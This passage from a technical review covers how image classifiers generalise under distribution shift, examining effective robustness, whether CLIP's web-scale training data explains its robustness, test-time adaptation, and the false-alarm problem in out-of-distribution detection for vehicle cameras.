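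Changing a network's size, its training time or the number of images of the original kind moved it along the line but not off it. Miller and colleagues trained networks on between 1% and 80% of CIFAR-10, and those with more images did better on both test sets, at the rate the line predicts. So extra dry-road photographs may well help a classifier in the rain, although the Occam bound doesn't guarantee this, but they don't help it more than their effect on the dry-road score would suggest.

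Older methods lie on the same lines. One of them, nearest neighbours, gives a new image the label of the most similar training images, which is about as close as a classifier can get to Yuille and Liu's "dictionary of templates". So a network's position on the line doesn't show whether it has learned to separate an object from its viewpoint and lighting or only stores templates.

The theory of changed distributions also does not predict these results. Ben-David and colleagues' bound limits how much accuracy can differ between the original and shifted distributions, so it predicts the shifted accuracy precisely only when the two accuracies are almost equal. Here they were far apart, but the original accuracy still predicted the shifted accuracy well.

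### Effective robustness, and what increases it

If better networks do better everywhere, a high score on a shifted test set doesn't show that a network has any particular resistance to the shift. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each network with the line. If β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for an ordinary network with original accuracy x, the *effective robustness* is

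ρ = shifted accuracy − β(original accuracy).

Suppose network A scores 80% on the original ImageNet images and 72% on the new ones in ImageNet-V2. Recht and colleagues' line for ImageNet-V2 predicts 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6%, so A has an effective robustness of 3.4 points. Network B scores 85% and 74%. The line predicts 74.2%, so B's effective robustness is about −0.2 points. B still classifies the new images more accurately than A, but only because it is a better network in general.

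Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 with standard training, 86 with a technique meant to increase robustness, and 30 trained on much more data. Most of the techniques gave no effective robustness on newly collected photographs. Robustness to artificial noise, blur and weather predicted robustness to natural shifts only weakly, if at all, so adding only artificial fog to a car's training images may not make its vision system more reliable in real fog.

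Training on larger and more varied data was the only thing that helped on several natural shifts, but the gains on the newly collected test sets were small. A network trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points, and one trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 gained 2.1. More data didn't guarantee a gain, since a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

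A network's effective robustness can also rise when its accuracy falls on both the original and the shifted test. Taori and colleagues tested networks on groups of neighbouring video frames that look alike to people, and counted the worst answer in each group. Networks trained on deliberately misleading images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one of these tests. But for ResNet-50s, this kind of training lowered worst-frame accuracy by an average of 8.5 points. Their original accuracy had fallen so far that even a poor result lay above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend a technique only if it also increases the shifted accuracy of the network it is applied to.

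The effects of pretraining suggest which kinds of variety in training images matter. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from scratch on the wildlife images, but the same line on satellite images. They suggest that this is because ImageNet shows animals and objects from many angles, which helps with a new wildlife camera, while satellite images are all taken from straight above. CLIP, a network trained on captioned web images, also lies above some of the lines, probably because its training images are varied.

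### Where the line breaks

On Camelyon17, accuracy at a new hospital has no clear linear relationship with held-out accuracy at familiar hospitals, so the held-out score is a poor guide for choosing a network. Among networks that were 95% accurate on samples from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each network didn't remove the spread, and strong artificial variation of the training images only reduced it.

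Even simple noise can weaken the linear relationship between models' accuracy on the original test images and their accuracy on altered ones. When Miller and colleagues added independent random noise to each pixel of CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44. It was 0.93 when the noise varied across neighbouring pixels and colours in the same way as the images.

Their theory offers a partial explanation. They model two classes as two round clouds of points in a space with d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and moves them in a random direction. For a classifier that separates the clouds with a flat boundary, they prove that

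Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy),

with a deviation that shrinks like 1/√d. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, an accuracy of 97.7% falls to about 92%. The proof works because a random direction in a space with many dimensions has almost nothing to do with the direction the classifier relies on. But if an adversary chose the direction after seeing the classifiers, equally accurate ones could end up with very different results.

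A shortcut can have the same effect without an adversary. Suppose that in a training collection, the rule "water means fish" is right for 95% of images, and a rule based on shape is right for 90%. In new photographs taken at a fish market, water is unrelated to the label, so the first rule's accuracy falls to 50% while the second's stays at 90%, and the rule that did better on the original test now does much worse than the other. If the new photographs were instead taken at another lake on a hazy day, both rules might lose a few points and keep their order.

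Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that many standard test sets tend to preserve the shortcuts networks learn from their training data. If relying on a shortcut reduced accuracy on the new images, improving the original score through that shortcut should lower the new score. When the two scores instead rise together along a straight line across many networks, the reason may be that the new test set preserves the shortcut, not that the networks avoid it. The drops on ObjectNet are still real, but the straight line is weaker evidence that networks will be reliable under every kind of shift.

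Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that the relation can even reverse, with higher original accuracy going along with lower shifted accuracy. Wrong labels in the training data and *nuisance features*, which are image details unrelated to the class, are enough to cause this. Intuitively, a network can fit a wrong label only by using some accidental detail of the image. Relying on such details may cause few errors on similar images but many when the details change. Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower limit on the shifted error for a simple linear classifier, and report that shortcuts can produce the same reversal.

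### Predicting the order of networks in advance

All of these comparisons need labelled images from the new source, which developers often don't have. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers an alternative that needs only unlabelled images and several networks. It uses the rate at which pairs of networks agree with each other, which also tends to follow a line.

Mahbub and Biswas's method, STAMP, doesn't use any images from the new source. It compares how much a network's answers vary within a class with how much they vary between classes:

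STAMP = 1 − SV/AV.

SV is the average squared distance between the probabilities that the network gives to two images of the same class, and AV is the same average for two images of different classes. If SV is a fifth of AV, the score is 0.8. The calculation uses 2,000 pairs of each kind from the original source and takes about 12 seconds per network.

They computed the score for 27 ImageNet networks and compared the networks' ranking by score with their ranking by accuracy on five shifted test sets. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical. The last column gives the correlation that remains after accounting for ImageNet accuracy.

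| Test set | Rank correlation | After accounting for ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 0.984 | 0.949 |
| Dollar Street | 0.940 | 0.804 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.928 | 0.755 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.911 | 0.700 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.905 | 0.662 |

(The paper also gives the adjusted figure for ObjectNet as 0.935.)

The correlations are impressive, but they come partly from the line. On Dollar Street, plain ImageNet accuracy already has a rank correlation of 0.902. The score does not depend on the new source, so it ranks the networks in the same order for drawings, foggy images and homes in other countries. It can do well on all five test sets only because the networks rank similarly on each. If the order changed between shifts, as it would between the lake and the fish market, no single ranking could be right for both.

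In a second study, Mahbub and Biswas tested 44 networks trained on chest X-rays, using pairs of X-rays from the same patient in place of images of the same class. The rank correlations were between 0.844 and 0.855 on three outside collections. On a fourth, which covers only pneumonia, the correlation was 0.311, and it rose to 0.663 when they computed the score for pneumonia alone. STAMP's average correlation across the four collections was 0.715, slightly below the 0.727 from ranking the networks by their performance on the original collection. STAMP's advantage is that it doesn't need disease labels for the X-rays, though the ImageNet version needs class labels to pair the images.

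They also derive an approximate limit on the shifted error, 4(1 − STAMP)/STAMP plus a term for the size of the shift. For the X-ray network with the highest score, 0.805, the first part alone is about 97%. STAMP is therefore useful for choosing between networks, but not for predicting how accurate the chosen one will be.

### More recent scores

Ordinary research networks still do worse on robustness test sets than on ImageNet. In *Separators for Enhancing Autoregressive Pretraining in Vision Mamba*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that their medium-sized network, which isn't among the strongest available, scored 83.5% on ImageNet and averaged 56.8% on five robustness test sets.

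Much larger models had already done far better. In 2022, Yu and colleagues reported that CoCa, a Google model trained on billions of web images, scored 82.7% on ObjectNet and 90.2% on ImageNet-A. It also scored 86.3% on ImageNet and 80.7% on ImageNet-V2. Recht and colleagues' line, extended slightly beyond the models they tested, predicts an ImageNet-V2 score of 75.6% for a model with CoCa's ImageNet score.

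## Whether web-scale training data removes the limit

CoCa's high scores on the shifted test sets have two possible explanations. Networks trained on web images may have learned to handle unfamiliar kinds of image, or few kinds may be unfamiliar to them, because the web has pictures of almost everything, including drawings, fog and overturned cars. An ordinary test set can't distinguish between these explanations, but only the first gives a reason to expect high scores under conditions that the web doesn't show.

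### Learning from captions

Most research on this question uses OpenAI's CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million images, each paired with text that accompanied it online (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). To cover many subjects, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each so that common subjects wouldn't crowd out rare ones.

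CLIP has two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. Each training step uses 32,768 images and their captions, so 32,768 of about a billion possible pairings are correct. The loss falls when the two lists point in similar directions for correct pairs and different directions for wrong ones. Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned to recognise ImageNet classes about twelve times more slowly than CLIP did.

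To classify a photograph, someone writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a car". The text network turns the text for class y into a list t_y, and the probability of that class for an image x is

p(y|x) = e^(cos(f(x), t_y)/γ) / Σ e^(cos(f(x), t_k)/γ),

where f(x) is the image's list and the sum runs over all classes k. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Training adjusts γ along with the weights. At 0.01, the smallest value that Radford and colleagues permitted, a class with a cosine of 0.30 gets about 150 times the probability of one with 0.25.

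This is *zero-shot* classification, because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the classes. Anyone can add "a car under a tarpaulin" to the list of names without retraining the network. But this is still closed-set recognition, because CLIP has to choose a name from the list.

### The gains of 2021

The best CLIP network classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test images correctly, about as many as the original ResNet-50, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Its accuracy also held up much better on photographs from other sources. Averaged over seven test sets whose images were distributed differently from ImageNet's, CLIP networks shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the other sets by up to 75%. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) credits two successors from 2021, ALIGN and BASIC, with showing that human-level robustness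 is possible with enough training data.

Much of CLIP's advantage disappeared when Radford and colleagues fitted a new final classifier to its image features using ImageNet's training labels. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4% on ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 points on the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R and by 3.8 on ObjectNet. The researchers wondered whether the new classifier had learned shortcuts that work only on ImageNet, but said they had no confident answer.

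"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", which introduced CLIP, also checked whether the model had seen the test images during training. Of 35 test datasets, nine had no detectable overlap with the training images. The median overlap was 2.2%, and the largest accuracy gain attributed to copies was 0.6 percentage points. ObjectNet's photographs are newer than CLIP's training set, so copies can't explain CLIP's score on that dataset. But nobody can verify how many copies the detector missed among 400 million images, and in one video dataset many of the "copies" it found were plain black frames.

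Training data can also cover a test condition without containing copies of the test images, and one of Radford and colleagues' own results suggests that this matters. CLIP reads printed text well, but it classified only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, which is worse than a simple statistical model that works directly on the pixels. Radford and colleagues searched the training set and found almost no images resembling MNIST digits. They concluded that CLIP does little about the underlying brittleness of deep learning and instead relies on its training set being so varied that any new image will resemble something in it, which they called "a naive assumption".

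The MNIST result can also support the hopeful view of web-scale data, since CLIP scored well above the 10% that guessing would give. It evidently applied much of what it had learned from printed and photographed digits to a kind of image it had hardly seen, but it was less accurate than a system trained on MNIST, for which the task is trivial.

### Where the robustness came from

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, so its scores alone don't show which difference mattered. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes, using effective robustness as the measure.

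| Possible cause | Evidence | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training images | Random subsets of the same data, in earlier studies | None |
| Captions in training | Captions or class labels for the same images | None |
| Wording of the class texts | More than 100 variations | No real gain |
| Contrastive loss | Several image-only methods, trained on ImageNet | Little or none |
| Source of the training images | Flickr photographs from another collection instead of ImageNet | Large |

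To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one network on the images with this text and another on the same images with their class labels. Both networks followed the same line on most of the shifted test sets, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with CLIP's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

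The other main experiment instead removed the language. It used YFCC-15M, a collection of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP training does produce extra robustness. Fang and colleagues trained a network on the photographs alone. To turn it into a classifier, they searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes and used only the 1.7 million images for which this gave a single label. The classifier was 35.7% accurate on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP network trained on all the images and captions.

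So captions help mainly by letting people train on a much more varied collection of images than anyone could label by hand. However, the networks in these experiments were weak, and Fang and colleagues didn't isolate the property of the images that matters. They call the better collections "more diverse", but diversity can help in two ways. A network may learn to separate an object from its style and surroundings, or the collection may just contain the styles and surroundings that the test sets use.

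### Removing lookalikes, then whole styles

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the second possibility by deleting training images. They used LAION-400M, the public web collection, because OpenAI hasn't released CLIP's training set. They measured the similarity of two images as the cosine between the vectors that a trained CLIP network produces for them.

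Classifiers are more accurate on images that resemble their training images. About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP network trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with near-duplicates, but only 35% of those with no similar training image.

This is only a correlation, because a sketch with many lookalikes online may also be a clear drawing of a common thing. The researchers therefore retrained CLIP on a reduced collection. For each test image, they removed every LAION image that resembled it more than the closest image in ImageNet's training set did. The test images were then no closer to the web collection than to ImageNet. The researchers started from a deduplicated version of LAION with about 200 million images. Cleaning it for six test sets at once left 187 million, about 6%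 fewer.

CLIP's accuracy fell somewhat on some test sets but stayed high overall. If lookalikes explained its success, accuracy should have dropped to around the level of networks trained on ImageNet.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), by several of the same researchers, challenges this result because removing the lookalikes of a sketched cat leaves sketched dogs and houses in the training set. The researchers sorted the collection by style, counting an image as *natural* if it preserves fine texture, as photographs do, and as a *rendition* if its textures are flat or simplified, as in most drawings and paintings. By a strict count, the original 200 million images included about 15.8 million renditions, and about 12 million of them, roughly three-quarters, remained after the first study's cleaning.

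For the second study, the researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to recognise the two styles. They tuned the classifiers so that 98% of the styles assigned were correct, which left most images unassigned. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. They also had to clean the test sets, because in several of them at least 5% of the images were in the wrong style. Even ImageNet's training set contains about 5,000 renditions by the strict count, so the styles in the older tests on drawings weren't entirely new to classifiers trained on it either.

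A CLIP network trained only on LAION-Natural did noticeably worse on renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that a significant part of CLIP's success on renditions comes from training on them, and that web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization".

"Illusion" seems too strong. LAION-Natural has less than a third of the images in the full collection, and a smaller training set lowers accuracy on everything. The classifiers also discarded a large middle group, including collages and photographs with drawn elements, which might have helped a network connect the two styles. In experiments with various mixtures of the two sets, training on one style gave some ability with the other. The results refute the idea that CLIP handled renditions as a completely new kind of image.

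The two studies are more compatible than their titles suggest. In the grid of car pictures, a learner that separates factors can fill in a missing combination but not a missing level. Removing the lookalikes of a sketched cat mostly eliminates a combination, since other sketches and other cats remain, and CLIP still performs well. Removing all renditions eliminates a level, or nearly so, and CLIP performs much worse. This interpretation goes beyond what either study tested, but it agrees with the experiments that withheld combinations of car model and viewpoint.

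### The price of another step in accuracy

Having some images of a thing may not be enough for a model to recognize it reliably. Udandarao and colleagues, in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), measured how accuracy depends on how often a concept appears in the training data. They took about 4,000 concepts, mostly class names, from 27 test datasets. For each concept, they searched the captions for its name, used an image-tagging network to find pictures that showed it, and counted the image-caption pairs that both searches found.

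Across many models and several web collections, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of this count:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of pairs).

Each equal gain in accuracy therefore requires multiplying the number of examples by the same factor. Suppose b is 10 points and a network recognises something half the time after 1,000 examples. It needs 10,000 examples to reach 60% and 100,000 to reach 70%. If one pair in 400,000 is an example of it, a collection of 400 million pairs supplies 1,000 examples, but supplying 100,000 would take 40 billion pairs.

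One objection is that rare concepts may be hard to classify for reasons other than rarity. Many of them are species of bird or types of aircraft, which are difficult to tell apart however many pictures a network has trained on, and a rare bird may be captioned just "bird". Udandarao and colleagues found the same trend after accounting for the similarity of test and training images, and in tests on artificial data, but neither check fully removes this objection. The straight line also can't continue forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. And the law describes training on whatever the web supplies. Someone who needs pictures of one rare thing can photograph it, which takes much less work than collecting another 39.6 billion pairs.

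For a car's camera, the more serious limitation is that the study counted images of each object without separating them by the conditions in which the object appeared. A photograph of a car on its roof counts as a photograph of a car, so the web collection may have millions of pictures of cars but only a handful of overturned ones.

### Tests for networks that have seen the web

The older test sets have become too easy or too familiar for the strongest networks. Meta's Perception Encoder, a 2025 network trained much like CLIP on several billion image-text pairs, reportedly scores 85.4% on ImageNet, 88.2% on ObjectNet and 92.6% on ImageNet-A. ObjectNet has fewer classes, so the higher score there doesn't mean its photographs are easier, but the drop of 40 to 45 points that networks showed on it in 2019 has clearly disappeared.

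Li and colleagues therefore designed *LAION-C* (2025) around six distortions that are unlikely to be common online. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of small pictures, and another covers it with stickers. They also showed the distorted images to people under laboratory conditions. The distortions seriously challenged many networks, including the multimodal models GPT-4o and Gemini, but the best networks matched or beat the best human observers.

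This is the strongest evidence for the hopeful view, because web training data presumably didn't include these distortions. But a distortion can destroy what people rely on and leave enough for a network, so equal scores don't mean equal ability on a snowy road. The distortions are also applied to ordinary objects in ordinary positions, which makes LAION-C closer to a test of damaged images than of new situations.

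Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, collected difficult cases from ordinary photographs, including street scenes from two driving datasets. They tested two networks, CLIP and BLIP-2, on labelled objects and kept those for which a network gave the correct name a low score or scored another name higher. The objects are usually common, but many are small, off to one side, partly hidden or oddly shaped. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, then had to say whether each image contained the object, a task on which guessing gives 50% accuracy.

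| Model | Ordinary cases | One network had trouble | Both had trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% |
| InternVL2.5 (8B) | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |

GPT-4o's recall fell from 95.7% on the ordinary cases to 71.0% on the hardest. Lin and colleagues take this to mean that the model misses far more of the objects present, which is the worse kind of mistake for a vehicle.

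As with ImageNet-A, the test cases were chosen because a network failed on them, so the scores don't show how common such cases are. Some of the tested models also use a version of CLIP to process images, so they may inherit its blind spots. Lin and colleagues partly addressed this second concern by picking the cases with two other networks instead, which changed the accuracy of four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, by at most about two points.

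It is less clear that these cases are out-of-distribution. Lin and colleagues argue that the selected combinations of image and object hardly overlap with the training data of open models, and that closed models show similar drops. But a half-hidden chair at the edge of a photograph is hard even for a network that has seen thousands of them, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show whether an image is new to the model or just hard. The models are also old, mostly from 2024, and their scores depended heavily on the wording of the question. Asking for step-by-step analysis raised Gemini's accuracy on the hardest cases from 63.5% to 73.5%, but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary cases from 92.0% to 78.1%. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that models trained on the web could still overlook common objects in cluttered scenes, but weak evidence about why, or about the models of late 2026.

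### Updating a network while it is in use

The classifiers discussed so far keep their weights fixed after training, as in the first premise of the pessimistic argument. *Test-time adaptation* lets the weights change as the classifier adjusts to the images it receives in use, without labels or access to its training data. For example, a car's classifier could in principle adapt when the car enters fog.

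Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, compared more than 20 test-time adaptation methods on the same mid-sized CLIP network. Some methods change a few of the network's numbers, some keep a record of earlier test images, and others only refine the answer to the current image. TPS, a method of the first kind, makes many altered copies of an image and keeps those on which CLIP is most confident. It then shifts the numbers that represent the class names so that CLIP's predictions on those copies become more certain.

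The table compares a few of them. Without adaptation, the network scores 66.7% on ImageNet itself.

| Method | What it does | Four natural shifts | Artificial distortions (ImageNet-C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2% | 25.5% |
| TPS | Shifts the numbers for each class name | 63.0% | 27.4% |
| OnZeta | Tracks how common each class seems to be | 59.9% | 29.4% |
| ZERO | Lets confident copies of the image vote | 60.9% | 23.0% |
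| DeYO | Adjusts the network's normalisation layers | 57.9% | 35.0% |

TPS gains almost six points on the natural shifts (ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch), but it also gains 3.6 on ImageNet, so part of this is general improvement. On the distortions, the network loses 41 points without adaptation, and even DeYO recovers only about nine. Two other methods reduce accuracy to below 5%, far worse than the network does without adaptation.

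Which method works best depends on what has changed. Noise and blur alter the overall statistics of an image, such as how strongly neighbouring pixels differ. Normalisation layers rescale the numbers inside a network to a standard range, so adjusting these layers can undo some of the change. On specialised datasets, such as satellite images or types of flower, the methods that accumulate information over many test images worked best. One of them, OnZeta, raised accuracy on one satellite dataset from 42% to 58%.

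Huang and colleagues found that the amount and quality of the evidence mattered more than how much a method optimised. With one prompt-tuning method, taking 20 adjustment steps per image instead of one raised accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1% but took 15 times as long. Taking a single step with more altered copies of the image raised accuracy nearly as much.

All these methods need a substitute for the missing labels, and most use the network's own confidence. In these tests, confidence was a good substitute on average, and its correlation with accuracy across batches of images was more than 0.9. But a network can still be confidently wrong on some images, and updating on those makes it more certain of the wrong answer. When Huang and colleagues let the prompt-tuning method accumulate its changes without resetting, accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images (just over a minute of video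 at 30 frames a second) and ended at around 3%.

Under Ben-David, Luu and colleagues' impossibility theorems, unlabelled images of a new condition aren't enough to tell whether the old labels still apply. In practice, adapting a network to such images can help it make better use of what it has already learned, for instance by correcting for low contrast. But if it never learned in training what distinguishes two things, it can't learn their names from unlabelled pictures of both.

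### A boundary that is further away and harder to see

A larger collection includes many more rare conditions. Of the 10,000 unusual situations that each occur in one image out of ten million, a collection of a million images missed about 9,000. A collection of 400 million would contain each situation about 40 times and would almost certainly miss none.

Suppose there are another 10,000 situations, each a thousand times rarer. The collection misses about 9,600 of them. Together, the missed situations make up only one image in a million, so the missing mass is tiny, but a test set of 50,000 images has a 95% chance of containing none of them. Testers would have to go through about 50 million images to find 50 examples, whereas an ordinary test set already had 50 in the fog example.

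The calculation also wrongly assumes that web images and road images come from the same source. People photograph and upload what they find interesting, usually in focus and in the middle of the picture. They rarely upload a photograph of a distant grey car taken through a dirty windscreen at dusk. Radford and colleagues mention a related gap. CLIP's performance could be close to random when classifying the distance to the nearest car in a photograph, a task unlikely to be in its training data.

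Even a web-scale training set is too small to cover every combination of factors. If all 400 million images showed cars, they would fill at most about 1% of the 35 billion cells in the grid. But a network that separates factors reasonably well doesn't need every cell, and the web supplies most levels of most factors, including snow, night and drawings. A lack of fog images was a plausible explanation for a failure in 2018, but it is a poor one for a network trained on the web. That network's training data is more likely to lack unusual combinations, things that captions don't mention, and views that only a vehicle's camera records.

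Web-scale datasets are too large for anyone to list these gaps by looking through the images, as Karpathy advised doing with smaller ones. Viewing 400 million images at one per second, without a break, would take almost 13 years. Outsiders can't search the training images of the leading commercial models, so when such a model misses a car, they usually can't tell whether its training data included many similar cars or none.

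## Detecting objects and conditions the classifier was not trained on

If a classifier can detect when an image falls into a gap in its training set, nobody needs to list the gaps in advance. A car that meets something unfamiliar could slow down or ask the driver to take over, whatever the thing is. The classifier's inability to know every case would not by itself make the car unsafe. This approach works only if a classifier trained on known classes can tell that an image shows something else.

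### Why the horse is a car

Suppose a classifier knows three classes: car, truck and bus. It gives each image three scores z, and the *softmax* function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃)).

A classifier with three classes, including car but not horse, gives a photograph of a car scores of 10, 4 and 2, which convert to a 99.7% probability of car. It gives a photograph of a horse scores of 3, −3 and −5. These scores are much lower, but the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, which are the same, so the horse photograph also gets a 99.7% probability of car. The classifier has no fourth probability for "none of these", so even when all three scores are equal, each class gets a probability of one third.

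Adding an "other" class requires training images for it, and no collection shows everything that isn't a vehicle. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) think this and several other remedies leave the basic problem unsolved.

### Open sets and open worlds

In *open-set recognition*, a classifier has to name images of known classes and reject all others. *Revisiting Open World Object Detection* (2022) credits Scheirer and colleagues, who wrote in 2013, with the first formal definition. Their concern was that an ordinary classifier can assign endless regions of the space of images to "car", including regions far from any car in the training set. They called the danger of accepting images there *open space risk*. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a collection of standard tests, define it as

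share of unknown images accepted / (share of unknown images accepted + share of known images accepted).

If a system accepts 95% of known images and 50% of unknown ones, its open space risk is 0.50/1.45, or about 34%. A system that accepts only a few very clear cars has almost no open space risk but is useless, so a classifier has to balance this risk against ordinary errors.

In *open-world recognition*, which Bendale and Boult (2014) defined in *Towards Open World Recognition*, the system rejects an unfamiliar object, a person labels it, and the system adds the new class to those it can recognize. The label supplies information that, according to the impossibility results for adaptation, unlabelled images can't. Bendale and Boult also prove that a threshold can balance the two kinds of error if the score is a sum of terms that shrink with distance from known examples.

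Like test-time adaptation, this approach changes the classifier's weights after deployment. But the system can learn only from objects it has rejected. If it accepts a horse as a car, the image is never sent to a person who could label it correctly.

### Three scores for unfamiliarity

Most detection methods leave the trained classifier unchanged. They compute a score for each image and flag the image if its score crosses a threshold.

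The simplest score is the *maximum softmax probability*, the largest probability the classifier assigns to any class. The detector flags an image if this score is below, say, 80%. This catches unfamiliar images that leave the classifier undecided, but it misses the horse above, whose score is well over the threshold.

The *energy score* skips the division that made the horse and the car look alike. It uses the logarithm of the sum,

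ln(e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃)),

which is about 10 for the car and 3 for the horse, so any threshold in between separates them. (The energy itself is the negative of this number.) Some detectors simply use the largest score, which is nearly the same. However, adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the cross-entropy loss, so training doesn't directly force unfamiliar images to have low scores. They often do, but there is no guarantee.

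A third approach measures *distance to the training features*. Just before its final layer, a network summarises each image as a list of numbers called features (2,048 of them in a ResNet-50). The developer averages the features of the training images in each class and records how they vary around these averages. The detector then computes the *Mahalanobis distance* from a new image to each class,

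(f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c),

and keeps the smallest. Here f is the new image's list, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the table of variances and covariances. The formula gives more weight to features that normally vary little. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a difference of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the distance for the first and 25 for the second.

*Mahalanobis++* (2025) improves on this by first scaling every list of features to the same length. Otherwise, the length affects the distance so strongly that unfamiliar images with small features look familiar. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead measure how much a new image would add to the diversity of the features in the classifier's likely classes. Their method keeps only one direction per class, so a ResNet-50 and the detector together take 0.8 milliseconds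 per image, compared with 65 milliseconds for a method based on Mahalanobis++.

### How many of the alarms are false

One of the two numbers researchers usually report is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector rates a random known image as more familiar than a random unknown one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

The *false-positive rate at 95% true positives* depends on what counts as a positive. In some papers the positives are the known images. With the threshold set so that 95% of known images pass, the rate is the share of unknown images that also pass. OpenOOD treats the unknown images as positives, so its rate is the share of known images wrongly flagged as unknown when the threshold is set to flag 95% of the unknown ones. Lower is better in both cases, but the two rates aren't interchangeable.

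Neither number reflects how rare unknown objects are. Suppose one in 1,000 images that a car's classifier receives shows something outside its classes. Among 100,000 images, 100 are unknown and 99,900 are known. A threshold that lets 95% of known images pass raises 4,995 false alarms. If the detector catches half the unknown images, 50 of its 5,045 alarms are real, so 99% are false. Even if it catches all 100, 98% of its alarms are false.

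At 30 images a second, this is about three false alarms every two seconds. The system could ignore alarms that don't last for several frames, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, so an ordinary car that sets off an alarm in one frame will probably set off another in the next. To catch 95 of the 100 unknown images and have half its alarms be real, the detector could flag only about 0.1% of the known images.

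### Rankings that change with the test

OpenOOD compares about 40 methods. Its "near" test sets contain unknown images that are hard to tell from known ones, and its "far" sets contain easier ones. For ImageNet, the researchers sorted the test sets by how well detectors did on them, so scores are lower on the near sets partly because of how those sets were chosen. The table gives the AUROC of six methods with a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

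| Method | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Largest score | 87.5% | 76.5% | 89.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Distance to the nearest training images | 90.6% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH (prunes the features before scoring) | 75.3% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

Of the six methods, ASH is the best on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. On the near ImageNet sets, it beats the simplest method by only about two points.

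The ranking of methods also changes with the network. Pasarkar and Dieng averaged the results of 12 methods over a ResNet-50 and two transformers, a newer type of network, on the five ImageNet sets from OpenOOD. ASH came last, with an average false-positive rate of 75.9%. Their own method came first at 39.0%, ahead of the method based on Mahalanobis++ at 45.1%, but other methods beat theirs on the ResNet-50 alone. *AdaSCALE* (2025) reports average rates between about 28% and 48% for one method on far test sets, depending on the network.

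On SSB-hard, the hardest of the five sets, Pasarkar and Dieng's false-positive rate was 76.1%. By OpenOOD's definition, this means that a detector that caught 95% of the unknown images would also flag about three-quarters of the ordinary ones.

### Unknown objects inside ImageNet

The hardest test of 2026 uses images that ImageNet mislabelled. Researchers who rechecked ImageNet's 50,000 validation images assigned none of the 1,000 classes to 2,597 of them. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) had annotators examine these images using reverse image searches and descriptions from a language model. They identified 655 that clearly show something outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray.

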